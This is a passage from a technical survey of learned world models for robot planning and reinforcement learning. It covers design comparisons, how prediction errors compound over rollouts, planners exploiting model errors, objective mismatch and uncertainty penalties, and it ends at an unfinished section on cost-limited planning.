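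Existing systems differ in so many ways that their results do not show which design is better. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares four versions built on the same pretrained video model. (A separate project from September, also called *OpenWAM* (2026), compares other design choices.) In the fourth version, called decoupled, the future video and the actions cannot influence each other. The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and on three real two-arm tasks: making toast, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups.

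| Design | LIBERO, average | LIBERO, long tasks only | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 97.6 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| Video, then actions | 98.6 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| Actions, then video | 96.8 | 95.4 | – |
| Decoupled | 98.0 | 97.0 | – |

Generating the video first worked slightly better than the other designs. All four score close to the maximum on LIBERO, so the benchmark can hardly separate them. The results also do not show that a predicted video helps the robot choose its actions, since the decoupled version came second and π0.5, which generates no video, has a published average of 96.9%. The video model's training mattered far more than the choice of design. When Yu and colleagues started from the original general-purpose video model instead of the version they had adapted to robot video, success on the long tasks fell from 97.8% to 68.4%.

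Separate stages let engineers replace one and keep the other. Yu and colleagues adapted the video stage to four new tasks and left the inverse model, which turns the video into actions, unchanged. An inverse model trained only on successful demonstrations, with access to the instruction and earlier frames, succeeded in 44.5% of trials. It did well on two tasks and failed every trial on the other two. Another inverse model, which received only the current observation and the predicted video and also trained on other actions tried from the same starting points, succeeded in 84%. With only one of these changes, the success rate was at most 47%.

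### Asking about other actions

A planner has to compare a proposed action with specific alternatives. If a world-action model outputs only its preferred action and a matching video, a user can accept or reject that action but cannot make this comparison.

Suppose a joint model of the point on the line has learned from the operator who steps right 80% of the time. Each sample gives an action and its result, so a user who wants to see a step to the left has to draw five samples on average. A step of $+3$, which the operator never made, will not appear however many samples the user draws. The user can find an action that satisfies a new rule, such as keeping the arm away from a glass, only if the samples happen to include one.

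A model that accepts any action as input removes this restriction, but its predictions may still be wrong. Yu and colleagues tested this with a forward model built from the same components. They ran 16 action sequences from the same saved simulator state and counted a predicted video as correct if it was closer to the true result of its own action sequence than to the results of the other 15.

The model trained only on successful demonstrations was correct in 21.1% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. Training on alternative actions instead raised accuracy to 71.3%. The test used the same kind of alternatives as that training, though from different starting states, so accuracy could be lower for other kinds of action.

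## How prediction errors grow over a rollout

A planner that looks 15 steps ahead runs the model 15 times, and from the second step on, the model's input is its own previous prediction. An error in one prediction therefore carries over into the next. The total error depends on how accurate each prediction is and on how much a slightly wrong input changes the model's output.

### A bound on the error

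Let $z_k$ be the real representation after $k$ steps and $\hat z_k$ the predicted one. Suppose the predictor $g$ has a one-step error of at most $e$ when its input is real. Suppose also that, for the same action, two inputs a distance $d$ apart lead to predictions at most $Ld$ apart. The factor $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The rule $x' = x + a$ has $L = 1$, because adding the same $a$ to two points doesn't change the distance between them.

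Let $d_k$ be the distance between $\hat z_k$ and $z_k$. Comparing both with the prediction that the model would have made from the real state gives

$$d_k \le \underbrace{\lVert g(\hat z_{k-1}, a) - g(z_{k-1}, a) \rVert}_{\text{old error, at most } L d_{k-1}} + \underbrace{\lVert g(z_{k-1}, a) - z_k \rVert}_{\text{new error, at most } e} .$$

The rollout starts from a real frame, so $d_0 = 0$. The error is then at most $e$ after one step and $e + Le$ after two. After $H$ steps,

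$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $eH$ when $L = 1$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general form that also covers random transitions. The table gives the bound for $e = 0.01$.

| Stretch factor $L$ | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

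With $L = 1.1$, a model that adds an error of at most $e = 1$ centimetre at each step could be nearly 12 metres off after 50 steps. Halving $e$ would only halve that figure, whereas reducing $L$ to 1 would cut it to half a metre. When $L$ is below 1, the bound levels off at $e/(1-L)$.

However, a low $L$ also shrinks real differences between scenes. At $L = 0.9$, the difference between any two scenes falls to about 0.5% of its size over 50 steps, so the model could not preserve information such as which side of the table a cup is on. Asadi and colleagues limited $L$ by capping the network's weights, then trained policies inside models of two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. An intermediate cap worked best in both tasks.

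The bound describes the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. A model that has learned $x' = x + a + 0.01$ reaches the bound exactly and is off by 0.5 after 50 steps. If the errors had the same typical size but independent random signs, the total error would usually be around $0.01 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$.

The bound can also come out too low if someone uses the wrong values for $e$ or $L$. Asadi and colleagues prove it both with the model's $L$ and with the real environment's, and they use the smaller of the two. With the model's $L$, as in the derivation above, $e$ is the error on real states, which can be measured on recordings. With the environment's $L$, $e$ has to be the error on the states that the model predicts. The theorem assumes that the same limit holds for every state and action, which isn't guaranteed for a trained network. Once a rollout leaves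 the region covered by the training data, the one-step error and the model's $L$ can both be much larger than anything measured on held-out recordings. Test scores are also usually average errors, while the bound requires the maximum error.

### What the errors look like

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) took a 450-step sequence of actions that makes a simulated one-legged robot hop. In the simulator, the robot's joints trace a regular wave. When the researchers ran the same actions through a learned model 1,000 times, the predictions spread further and further apart until the wave was no longer recognisable.

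Predicted images can also drift from the real ones. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the style of LeWorldModel that also learned to reconstruct images, and replayed 100 recorded actions of a simulated robot arm. From step 50, the predicted images deviated substantially from the real ones in several recordings, and by step 100 they were severely corrupted in all three examples from LIBERO's long tasks.

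Small objects can vanish, as the bullets did in the Atari models of Oh and colleagues. If the model receives only recent frames, it cannot restore a bullet that is missing from all of them. Objects can also turn into something else, as items in the player's inventory sometimes do in Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft.

Contact turns a small error into a large one. Suppose the real gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a cup's handle, but the model places it on the handle. The model predicts that the cup rises, while the real cup stays on the table. Two nearly identical positions lead to very different outcomes, so $L$ is very large at this step even if it is close to 1 for the rest of the movement. Such errors probably help explain why policies almost never managed to close a laptop in Ctrl-World.

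### Training on the model's own predictions

Under teacher forcing, the model receives only real inputs during training, but in a rollout it receives its own predictions. On the strip of pixels, every training frame has one bright pixel. After an unpredictable gust, the model might output two half-bright pixels, and its next input is then unlike any training frame. *CARE-WM* (2026) proposes that this mismatch, often called exposure bias, is a key source of rollout error in models such as LeWorldModel.

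The usual remedy is to include predictions in the training inputs, as the rollout losses of V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA do. *SkipWorld* (2026) applies this to a navigation model. After each prediction, the training procedure drops the oldest representation from the model's input and appends the new prediction, as a planner would. *FeelWorld* (2026), which predicts contact and slip from a camera and touch sensors, combines rollouts with random noise added to the inputs and scaled to approximate the model's errors. Adding noise takes less computation because it requires no extra predictions, but the noise is random and the model's errors may be systematic.

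*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect on the Robotic World Model, a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model predicts 45 body measurements, such as joint angles and torques, 50 times a second, without a camera. Singh trained versions of it on ten simulated recordings of 20 seconds each, holding out each one in turn. At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, training on the model's own eight-step rollouts beat one-step training on all ten held-out recordings. Models trained only on real inputs were more accurate at a single step, but after 100 steps they had 2.0 to 2.6 times the error of the model trained on rollouts.

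A model with a larger one-step error can have a lower error bound over a long rollout. Take one model with $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, and another with twice the one-step error but $L = 0.9$. The second model's bound is higher after 5 steps, at 0.08 compared with 0.05, but it is lower from step 17 onward. After 50 steps it is 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the first model. Singh found that the length of the training rollouts determined whether a model amplified or damped its own errors.

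Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, apply the same idea to images. In their model, SALT, the predictor has the form

$$\hat z_{t+1} = A(a_t)\, z_t + B(a_t),$$

where the action determines both the matrix $A$ and the vector $B$. An existing error is simply multiplied by $A$, so its growth depends only on the actions and not on the scene. LeWorldModel has no such structure. When Zhang and colleagues approximated its error growth by matrices of this kind, leaving out the effect of earlier frames, the approximation missed about 10% of the rollout error at 5 steps and 49% at 20.

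Zhang and colleagues trained SALT on five-step rollouts. Its one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times LeWorldModel's, although each model has its own encoder, so the two errors are measured in different representations. SALT's average planning success on four simulated tasks was nevertheless higher, at 92.7% compared with 82.7%. Most of the difference came from OGBench-Cube, where success rose from 67% to 94%. On Push-T the gain was less than one percentage point. In some OGBench-Cube failures, a plan's estimated cost was low at first but rose sharply when the model later received the real frame. These failures fell from 23.3% of trials with LeWorldModel to 2.0% with SALT. SALT changes both the predictor's form and its training, so the effect of rollout training alone is unclear. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated only one trained model per method on each task.

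Rollout training requires extra computation because the model has to make its predictions one after another. It can also reintroduce averaging. If gusts strike at random during a ten-step rollout, a deterministic model trained on squared error does best by predicting the mean of all the positions the point might reach.

Lower prediction error may not lead to better behaviour. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released Robotic World Model on data from a physics simulator. All 18 predicted the simulator better than the original did at one and eight steps, yet policies trained in 13 of them could not walk, while those trained in the original could. The study covers only one gait on flat ground and used no physical robot, and the models it trained from scratch used about 0.1% as much data as was reported for the original.

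### Hierarchical Forcing

Tang and colleagues call their version of rollout training Hierarchical Forcing. The model receives a window of $K$ successive representations and predicts the next one at every position, using only that position and earlier ones. At first, all $K$ inputs are real. The window then moves forward by one, dropping its oldest entry and taking in the newest prediction, until after $K$ moves it contains only predictions. The loss covers every position in all $R$ windows,

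$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r,\,i}\; \lVert \hat z_{r,i} - z_{r+i+1} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat z_{r,i}$ is the prediction at position $i$ of window $r$ (both counted from 0), and $z_{r+i+1}$ is the real representation $r+i+1$ model steps after the start.

This method was compared with two alternatives that use the same network. One, like LeWorldModel, trains only on one-step predictions from real inputs. The other, "recursive only", feeds its predictions back as inputs but applies the loss only to the last position in each window. All three models also learned to reconstruct images. The test used ten held-out recordings from LIBERO's long tasks. Each rollout covered 100 environment steps in 20 predictions of five steps each. The last column shows the success rate of a robot policy trained on each model's rollouts.

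| Training method | Image accuracy at step 100 (PSNR, decibels) | Average over the rollout (decibels) | Policy success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, as in LeWorldModel | 15.53 | 18.51 | 61.4 |
| Recursive only | 23.84 | 25.65 | 68.0 |
| Hierarchical Forcing | 25.22 | 27.90 | 71.2 |

The gain of 9.7 decibels at step 100 means that the squared pixel error is roughly nine times smaller. Feeding predictions back into the model accounts for 8.3 decibels of the gain, and applying the loss at every position accounts for the other 1.4.

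The effect on the policy is smaller. The policy corrects the actions of π0.5, which succeeded in 52% of trials on its own, so even the model with the worst drift was useful for training. This may be partly because the training rollouts covered only 50 steps, about where the drift became severe. The success rates are consistent with 500 trials each, which would make the 3-point lead over the recursive-only version about one standard error. A Dreamer-style model reached 69.6% on the same tasks. Training the world model with Hierarchical Forcing took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

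### Short rollouts from real states

Errors have less time to grow in a short rollout. Janner and colleagues based their training method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), on this idea. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it passes through. The method then picks stored states at random, runs the model for $k$ steps from each under the current policy, and trains the policy on the results. Rollouts can therefore stay short even when an episode lasts 1,000 steps. DreamerV3 similarly runs 16-step rollouts from stored frames.

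Long rollouts are particularly harmful when the score depends on every step. With $L = 1$, the error at step $k$ can reach $ek$, so the errors over $H$ steps can sum to $eH(H+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this quadratic growth as a major problem in model learning.

Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case guarantee for their method, which was strongest at $k = 0$, where the model is not used at all. They had assumed that the model becomes much less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this loss of accuracy, it shrank with more training data. With the measured rate in the formula, short rollouts were worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

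On the simulated hopping robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but worked less well, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate. On a four-legged task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million. These experiments used numerical states from a physics simulator instead of images.

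MBPO still needs real experience for the starting points of its rollouts, some of which come from older versions of the policy. It also performs 20 to 40 policy updates per real step. A short rollout may end before the agent receives any reward. Tang and colleagues had this problem because their model gives a reward only when the task is complete. They tried rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 50 worked best. They also started most early rollouts close enough to the end of the task for the agent to complete it, then gradually moved the starting points back.

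The best rollout length also varies across the state space. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

### Fewer predictions over the same time

Another way to limit compounding errors is to predict several steps at once. IRASim predicts frames in blocks of 15, so no frame within a block depends on a finished prediction of the previous frame. Other systems predict a distant state directly from the first frame and the whole action sequence.

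A direct predictor is hard to train because it must learn the effects of whole action sequences. With two actions, there are two cases to learn for one step but 32,768 for 15 steps. A model that predicts one step at a time can combine effects it has learned separately, while a direct predictor must also learn how they combine. According to *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a separate model for each distance ahead makes learning significantly more complex than using a single model. The paper presents diffusion models as a more efficient recent alternative.

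A model can also take longer steps. LeWorldModel and Hierarchical Forcing both predict the result of five actions at a time, so 50 environment steps take 10 predictions. But if each longer prediction has five times the error, and $L$ is 1, the bound after 50 steps is still 0.50. Longer steps help only if one long prediction is more accurate than five short ones in a row.

Two-level designs use both step lengths. A coarse model might plan 50 steps as five jumps of ten, and a fine model would then find the ten actions for each jump. Neither would have to make more than ten predictions in a row. However, the designer has to train a second model and decide how to describe an action that lasts ten steps. The coarse plan may also include a state that the fine model cannot find a way to reach. The fine model's errors still compound within each jump, so *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*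 (2026) trains its fine model with both teacher forcing and a multi-step rollout loss.

### Earlier frames and new observations

Memory helps when the information missing from a prediction was visible earlier, which is why Ctrl-World receives past frames. If those frames are real, they also contain no prediction errors. A fixed window protects less against these errors in a long rollout, because predictions soon replace all the real frames in it. A longer memory takes more computation and can eventually make plans worse, as it did in Terver and colleagues' tests.

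A new observation removes the accumulated error. If an agent plans 50 steps ahead with $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1$ but observes and replans after every 5, the predictions for the actions it carries out are never off by more than 0.05. The prediction for the last step of each plan can still be off by 0.50, which may lead the agent to start along a bad route. Replanning also takes time, and there are no new observations when a policy is trained or tested entirely inside the model.

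### Horizons on real robots

The table lists rollout lengths for systems whose developers also tested them on real robots. The figures for RWM-U, the successor to the Robotic World Model, come from Singh's description.

| System | Length of rollout | What the rollouts were for |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 1 action | Planning, with a new frame after each action |
| Deep Visual Foresight | about 0.8 seconds | Planning, with a new command every 0.2 seconds |
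| Tang and colleagues | 50 steps (10 predictions) | Training a policy for a two-armed robot |
| RWM-U | 100 steps (2 seconds) | Training a walking policy from body measurements |
| Interactive World Simulator | more than 10 minutes | Recording demonstrations and testing policies |

Each planner in the table looks ahead by less than a second or by only a single action. The longer rollouts were used to train or test policies, which then ran on the robot with real observations. Success on the robot is therefore only indirect evidence that the rollouts were accurate. Tang and colleagues tested two tasks, putting pens into a holder and plugging in a charger, with 20 trials each. Their policy outperformed both π0.5 and the Dreamer-style alternative, but in these trials they did not compare the predicted states with what the robot then did.

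The ten-minute figure for the Interactive World Simulator (9,000 frames at 15 frames per second) measures stability, which is a weaker property than accuracy. A model with $L$ below 1 can keep its error below a fixed limit for that long and still fail to preserve differences between scenes that a task depends on. The correlation between policies' scores in the model and in the real world is stronger evidence for these models than their stability.

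## How planning exploits the model's errors

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted score, so it favours good plans but also plans whose scores the model overestimates. Researchers call the second effect model exploitation. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments with a shooter game, for example, one controller did well inside a model where the monsters never fired, but it failed in the real game.

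### Why the best plan looks too good

Suppose that all plans are equally good, with a true score of 0, and that the model's score for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's scores are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score. The second column of the table shows how high that score is on average.

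| Plans compared | Average score of the best-looking plan (true score 0) | Chance of sampling a one-in-1,000 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% |

The model is the same in every row, so the chosen plan's score becomes less trustworthy purely because the planner searches more.

Real plans differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 1, half of the top-scoring plan's predicted advantage is real on average. The best of 1,000 plans then has a predicted score of about 4.6 and a true score of about 2.3. Searching more plans still finds better ones, but the overestimate also grows.

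Search can also make the outcome worse if the errors are rare and large. Suppose that for one plan in 1,000, the model predicts a huge success but the plan actually ends in a crash. The last column shows how often the planner samples at least one such plan, which it will then choose. This rarely happens with 10 samples, but with 10,000 the planner crashes almost every time.

When IRASim was trained only on expert demonstrations, using it to pick the best-looking of 50 proposals made a block-pushing policy perform worse than it did without the model. Random scoring errors would have left performance about the same, because choosing by noise is the same as choosing at random. The model must therefore have systematically overrated bad proposals.

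The figures in the table don't apply directly to a real planner. Similar plans pass through similar states and share their errors, so 1,000 samples give fewer than 1,000 independent chances for an error to make a plan look better than it is. But the cross-entropy method resamples around the plans that scored best, which concentrates the search where the model overestimates how well plans will do.

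*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training a policy inside the model has the same effect, because it also searches for actions with a high predicted return. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. A test on recorded behaviour may hardly cover those parts.

### Objective mismatch

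Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average prediction error and then use it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the gap between these two aims.

A more accurate model can give worse control, as the example of the point on the line shows. Model A predicts every position 0.1 too far to the right, so its mean squared error is 0.01. Model B is exact except at a wall, where it predicts that the point passes through, an error of 1. If one recorded step in 1,000 runs into the wall, B's mean squared error is 0.001, a tenth of A's. A planner that uses A stops 0.1 short of its goal. A planner that uses B pushes the point against the wall forever if the goal is behind it.

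Lambert and colleagues tested whether better predictions led to better control in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 models for the first and 2,400 for the second, all on numerical states instead of images. Models that assigned a higher probability to expert recordings tended to achieve higher reward, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states. During training on the cart task, control eventually got worse while the error on held-out data was still slowly falling.

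In another experiment, an automatic search changed only the last layer of one model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the predictions became slightly more accurate by the usual measure. This shows that an accurate model can still lead to poor control, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model.

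*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), reports that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) compared four models of a simulated robot that avoids obstacles using lidar. The most accurate model had half the error of the least accurate, but their collision rates were close, at 12% and 14%. With an ensemble that had the second-lowest error, the robot collided in 38% of episodes.

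In RoboJEPA, by contrast, rollout error tracked planning success. Both findings can hold because the comparisons differ. Zholus and colleagues compared models whose training compute varied almost 5,000-fold, and over such a range nearly all predictions improve, including those that determine which plan is chosen. Their models also shared one encoder, and they measured error over a nine-step rollout, using the same distance that the planner minimises. Lambert and colleagues measured one-step predictions, which are further removed from what a planner uses.

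Even within RoboJEPA, average error does not fully predict planning success. On a simulated object-pushing task, no model succeeded until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ operations, although the error had been falling smoothly long before that. Rollout length also matters. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, tested on recordings of an unfamiliar robot, favoured the recorded actions one step ahead but was close to chance ten steps ahead. It recommends comparing prediction and planning at the same rollout length.

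A planner's score can also be wrong when the prediction is right. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a planner for a robot arm succeeded in 35.2% of trials with V-JEPA 2.1's representation and predictor. A better predictor raised this to 58.3%, and Slot-JEPA, which represents objects separately, reached 86.1%. Part of the remaining gap came from the planner's score, which is the distance to the goal image. Even when computed from real frames, this distance tracked the gripper's true distance less closely with V-JEPA 2.1 than with Slot-JEPA.

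One remedy is to make the model most accurate where accuracy matters for the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the best trajectory, which helped when data was scarce. But this requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and a model trained only on examples very close to it gave poor control as soon as the agent strayed from it.

### Ensembles and the uncertainty penalty

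A planner could avoid many overrated plans if it could detect where the model lacked training data. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network predicts a probability distribution, which accounts for randomness such as a gust of wind. Disagreement between the networks indicates that the training data were insufficient to predict what happens.

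With $M$ networks $g_1, \dots, g_M$, a common measure of disagreement is

$$u(z,a) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert g_m(z,a) - \mu(z,a) \rVert^2, \qquad \mu(z,a) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(z,a).$$

Suppose the recordings of the point on the line contain only steps of $+1$ and $-1$. For a step of $+1$ from 5, five networks all predict about 6, so $u$ is near zero. For a step of $+3$, they might predict 8.0, 7.1, 9.2, 6.4 and 8.3, which gives $u = 0.94$.

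PETS averages the predicted reward over the ensemble. If five networks had independent scoring errors, averaging would cut their standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, and the top-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans would be overrated by 1.4 instead of 3.2. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks share. If no recording shows the point hitting the wall, all five may predict that it passes through, so their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is right.

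MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, goes further and subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(z,a) = \hat r(z,a) - \lambda\, u(z,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. MOPO is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying its actions in the real environment.

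Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 5, and plan B has a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. If the agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the uncertainty from the reward, it prefers A by 7.5 to 6.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$, but prefers B by 6 to 5 when $\lambda = 1$. Doubling the uncertainty estimates has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so the agent's choice depends on the size of the estimates as well as on which plans are more uncertain.

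RWM-U, the walking-robot model trained on body measurements, penalises disagreement among five networks. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested whether this disagreement ranks the model's errors correctly and matches their size. It ranked them well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error over 100 steps, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correctly scaled normal distribution.

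This happens partly because, after each step of a rollout, RWM-U gives all five networks the average of their predictions as the next input, so their differences can't build up the way the real error does. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The networks also share most of their layers, which limits how their predictions can differ.

A larger $\lambda$ can correct an uncertainty estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but not one whose shortfall changes over the rollout. Rescaling the estimate separately for each horizon brought the share of errors within one standard deviation to its proper level, but larger errors, which a planner is most likely to exploit, remained more common than predicted. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

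### Uncertainty in image-based models

These methods were developed on numerical states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement is equally informative in Dreamer-type models, which learn from images. They trained models on four simulated movement tasks, five times per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next representation. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the error.

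At the start of a rollout, disagreement was higher for unfamiliar states than for familiar ones. After a few steps it fell to the familiar level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift towards regions of the representation that the training data covered well. In a comparison model that used numerical states, predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable and highly uncertain, which a penalty could detect.

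This could happen with the point on the line. Suppose the recordings never go beyond 90 and the point is really at 95. A model that has learned only familiar representations may place it at 85, where all the networks have plenty of data and agree on the next step. Their disagreement would then be close to zero, even though the error is 10.

The models also predicted too much reward during these rollouts. Berger and colleagues suggest that successful policies visit the familiar regions, so the models predict high reward as rollouts drift towards them. Exploitation may also contribute, because the policy was trained on the same model's predicted rewards. Berger and colleagues measured the mismatch between disagreement and error directly, but their evidence for the drift comes mostly from inspecting two-dimensional plots of the representations, and they present the drift as an observation rather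 than a definitive finding.

The image-based planner in *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead treats disagreement among futures sampled from one model as a reason to explore, because visiting uncertain places provides information. Whether the planning objective rewards or penalizes uncertainty thus depends on whether the agent can tolerate unexpected outcomes.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses real data to correct uncertainty estimates. Conformal calibration enlarges the predicted range until it contains the true result in a chosen share of test cases, here 90%. The paper's planner slowed down in uncertain regions and reached its subgoals safely. The 90% guarantee covers only one step, and the extension to longer plans is a heuristic.

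### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

A planner can also avoid unfamiliar predictions by keeping to actions like those in the recordings. LeWAM penalises plans that move far from its learned policy's proposals, and Dreamer 4 keeps its policy close to one that imitates the players. Neither method needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to predict transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predicted transitions look fake. Both are trained on the same objective, a lower bound on the expected reward, so the method also addresses objective mismatch.

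Limits of this kind rule out good plans along with overrated ones. If every recorded operator carried a cup around the long side of a table, a strict limit would exclude the shorter route even if the model predicted its outcome perfectly. A limit on individual actions can also let overrated plans through when only the combinations of positions and actions are rare, as in Nam and colleagues' Avoid-T task.

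### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline learning needs an uncertainty penalty. They give an example with two slot machines, where the recordings show only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine, even if the second pays far more. Their agent tries the second machine briefly and then stays with the better one.

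NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. Every training rollout uses one model from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognise from experience which version it is in and adapt. The policy is trained to maximise the average reward over the ensemble rather than the worst-case reward.

Removing the penalty brings back exploitation, because the policy chooses actions whose long-term value the value function overestimates. Ni and colleagues reduce this with long rollouts. After $H$ predicted steps, the value function's estimate has weight $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.08 after 256. Most of the estimated return in a long rollout therefore comes from rewards predicted by the model, which helps only if those predictions remain accurate.

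NEUBAY's rollouts typically last 64 to 512 steps. Normalising the activity inside the network keeps the predictions from diverging, and a rollout stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recordings. Uncertainty therefore still limits what the policy can learn from, although it no longer lowers the reward. Lowering the threshold so that 10% of the recorded data exceeded it made rollouts stop earlier, and the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the short rollouts led to severe overestimation.

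The table compares NEUBAY's average score on each group of tasks with that of the best competing method Ni and colleagues cite. For the last two groups, the competitor is the best cited method that also uses a learned model.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
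| Maze with a four-legged robot (AntMaze) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY has the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets but does not lead in any of the four groups. It does best when the recorded behaviour is poor or fairly varied and worst when that behaviour is narrow. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed the D4RL average, while the largest penalty lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Penalties are therefore not always necessary, but the results don't show that dropping them is generally better.

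The result may not carry over to robots with cameras, because NEUBAY learned from low-dimensional simulator states, not images. If disagreement falls while error grows, as Berger and colleagues found with images, NEUBAY's stopping rule could let bad rollouts continue. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by measuring performance in the true environment, which is common practice but impossible for a user who has only offline data. They recommend bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

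### Checks against real outcomes

A model can predict a dangerous outcome with certainty, such as a robot hitting the wall it is driving toward. Wang tested several penalties in the lidar navigation task with the same model and planner. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Penalty weight | Ensemble disagreement | Collision predictor trained on past episodes | Predicted time to collision | Smallest predicted lidar distance |
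|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was below 0.15. Wang argues that penalising disagreement steers the robot towards predictable places, which may be close to obstacles. It is clearer that the penalty failed to help than that it did harm, because the rise from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors if the 200 episodes per setting are treated as independent.

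The comparison does not refute MOPO, whose penalty guards against overestimated rewards. Without a penalty, Wang's planner minimised only the distance to the goal, so the other three terms were the first part of its objective that directly favoured avoiding obstacles. The lidar distances also came from the model's own rollouts, so a planner could still exploit errors in them. The collision predictor depends more directly on experience, since it learned from episodes that actually ended in a crash. Wang recommends testing any warning signal against real outcomes before a planner uses it.

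Testers can check the plan's score by running the plans that the planner chose and comparing the predicted results with the real ones. A model may have no average error on random recordings and still overrate the chosen plans by several standard deviations. When real trials are expensive, a second model trained on separate recordings can score the chosen plan again. The second score is free of the selection effect if the two models' errors are independent, but it will miss any error that they share.

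Failed plans can become training data, as they do when DreamerV3 acts in the real environment. The planner may then exploit a different error, so testers have to measure the gap between predicted and actual results again after each model update and whenever the planner searches more widely.

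## What this means for the safety and predictability of agents

An agent that plans with an explicit world model appears easier to keep safe than one that turns camera images directly into actions. Its planner can check the predicted outcome of each plan against safety rules before the agent moves. The agent can also stop when the real frame differs greatly from the predicted one. Because the goal is separate from the model, engineers can change the goal without retraining the model.

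Separating the world model from the goal makes an agent's choices easier to predict. Given the same frame, goal and random numbers, a planner always chooses the same plan, so a tester can try a new goal on a computer before giving it to a robot. The test shows what the agent will attempt, but the result in the real world depends on the model's accuracy. The separation is incomplete in agents such as MuZero, which learns its representation from a task's rewards.

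### Planning under a cost limit

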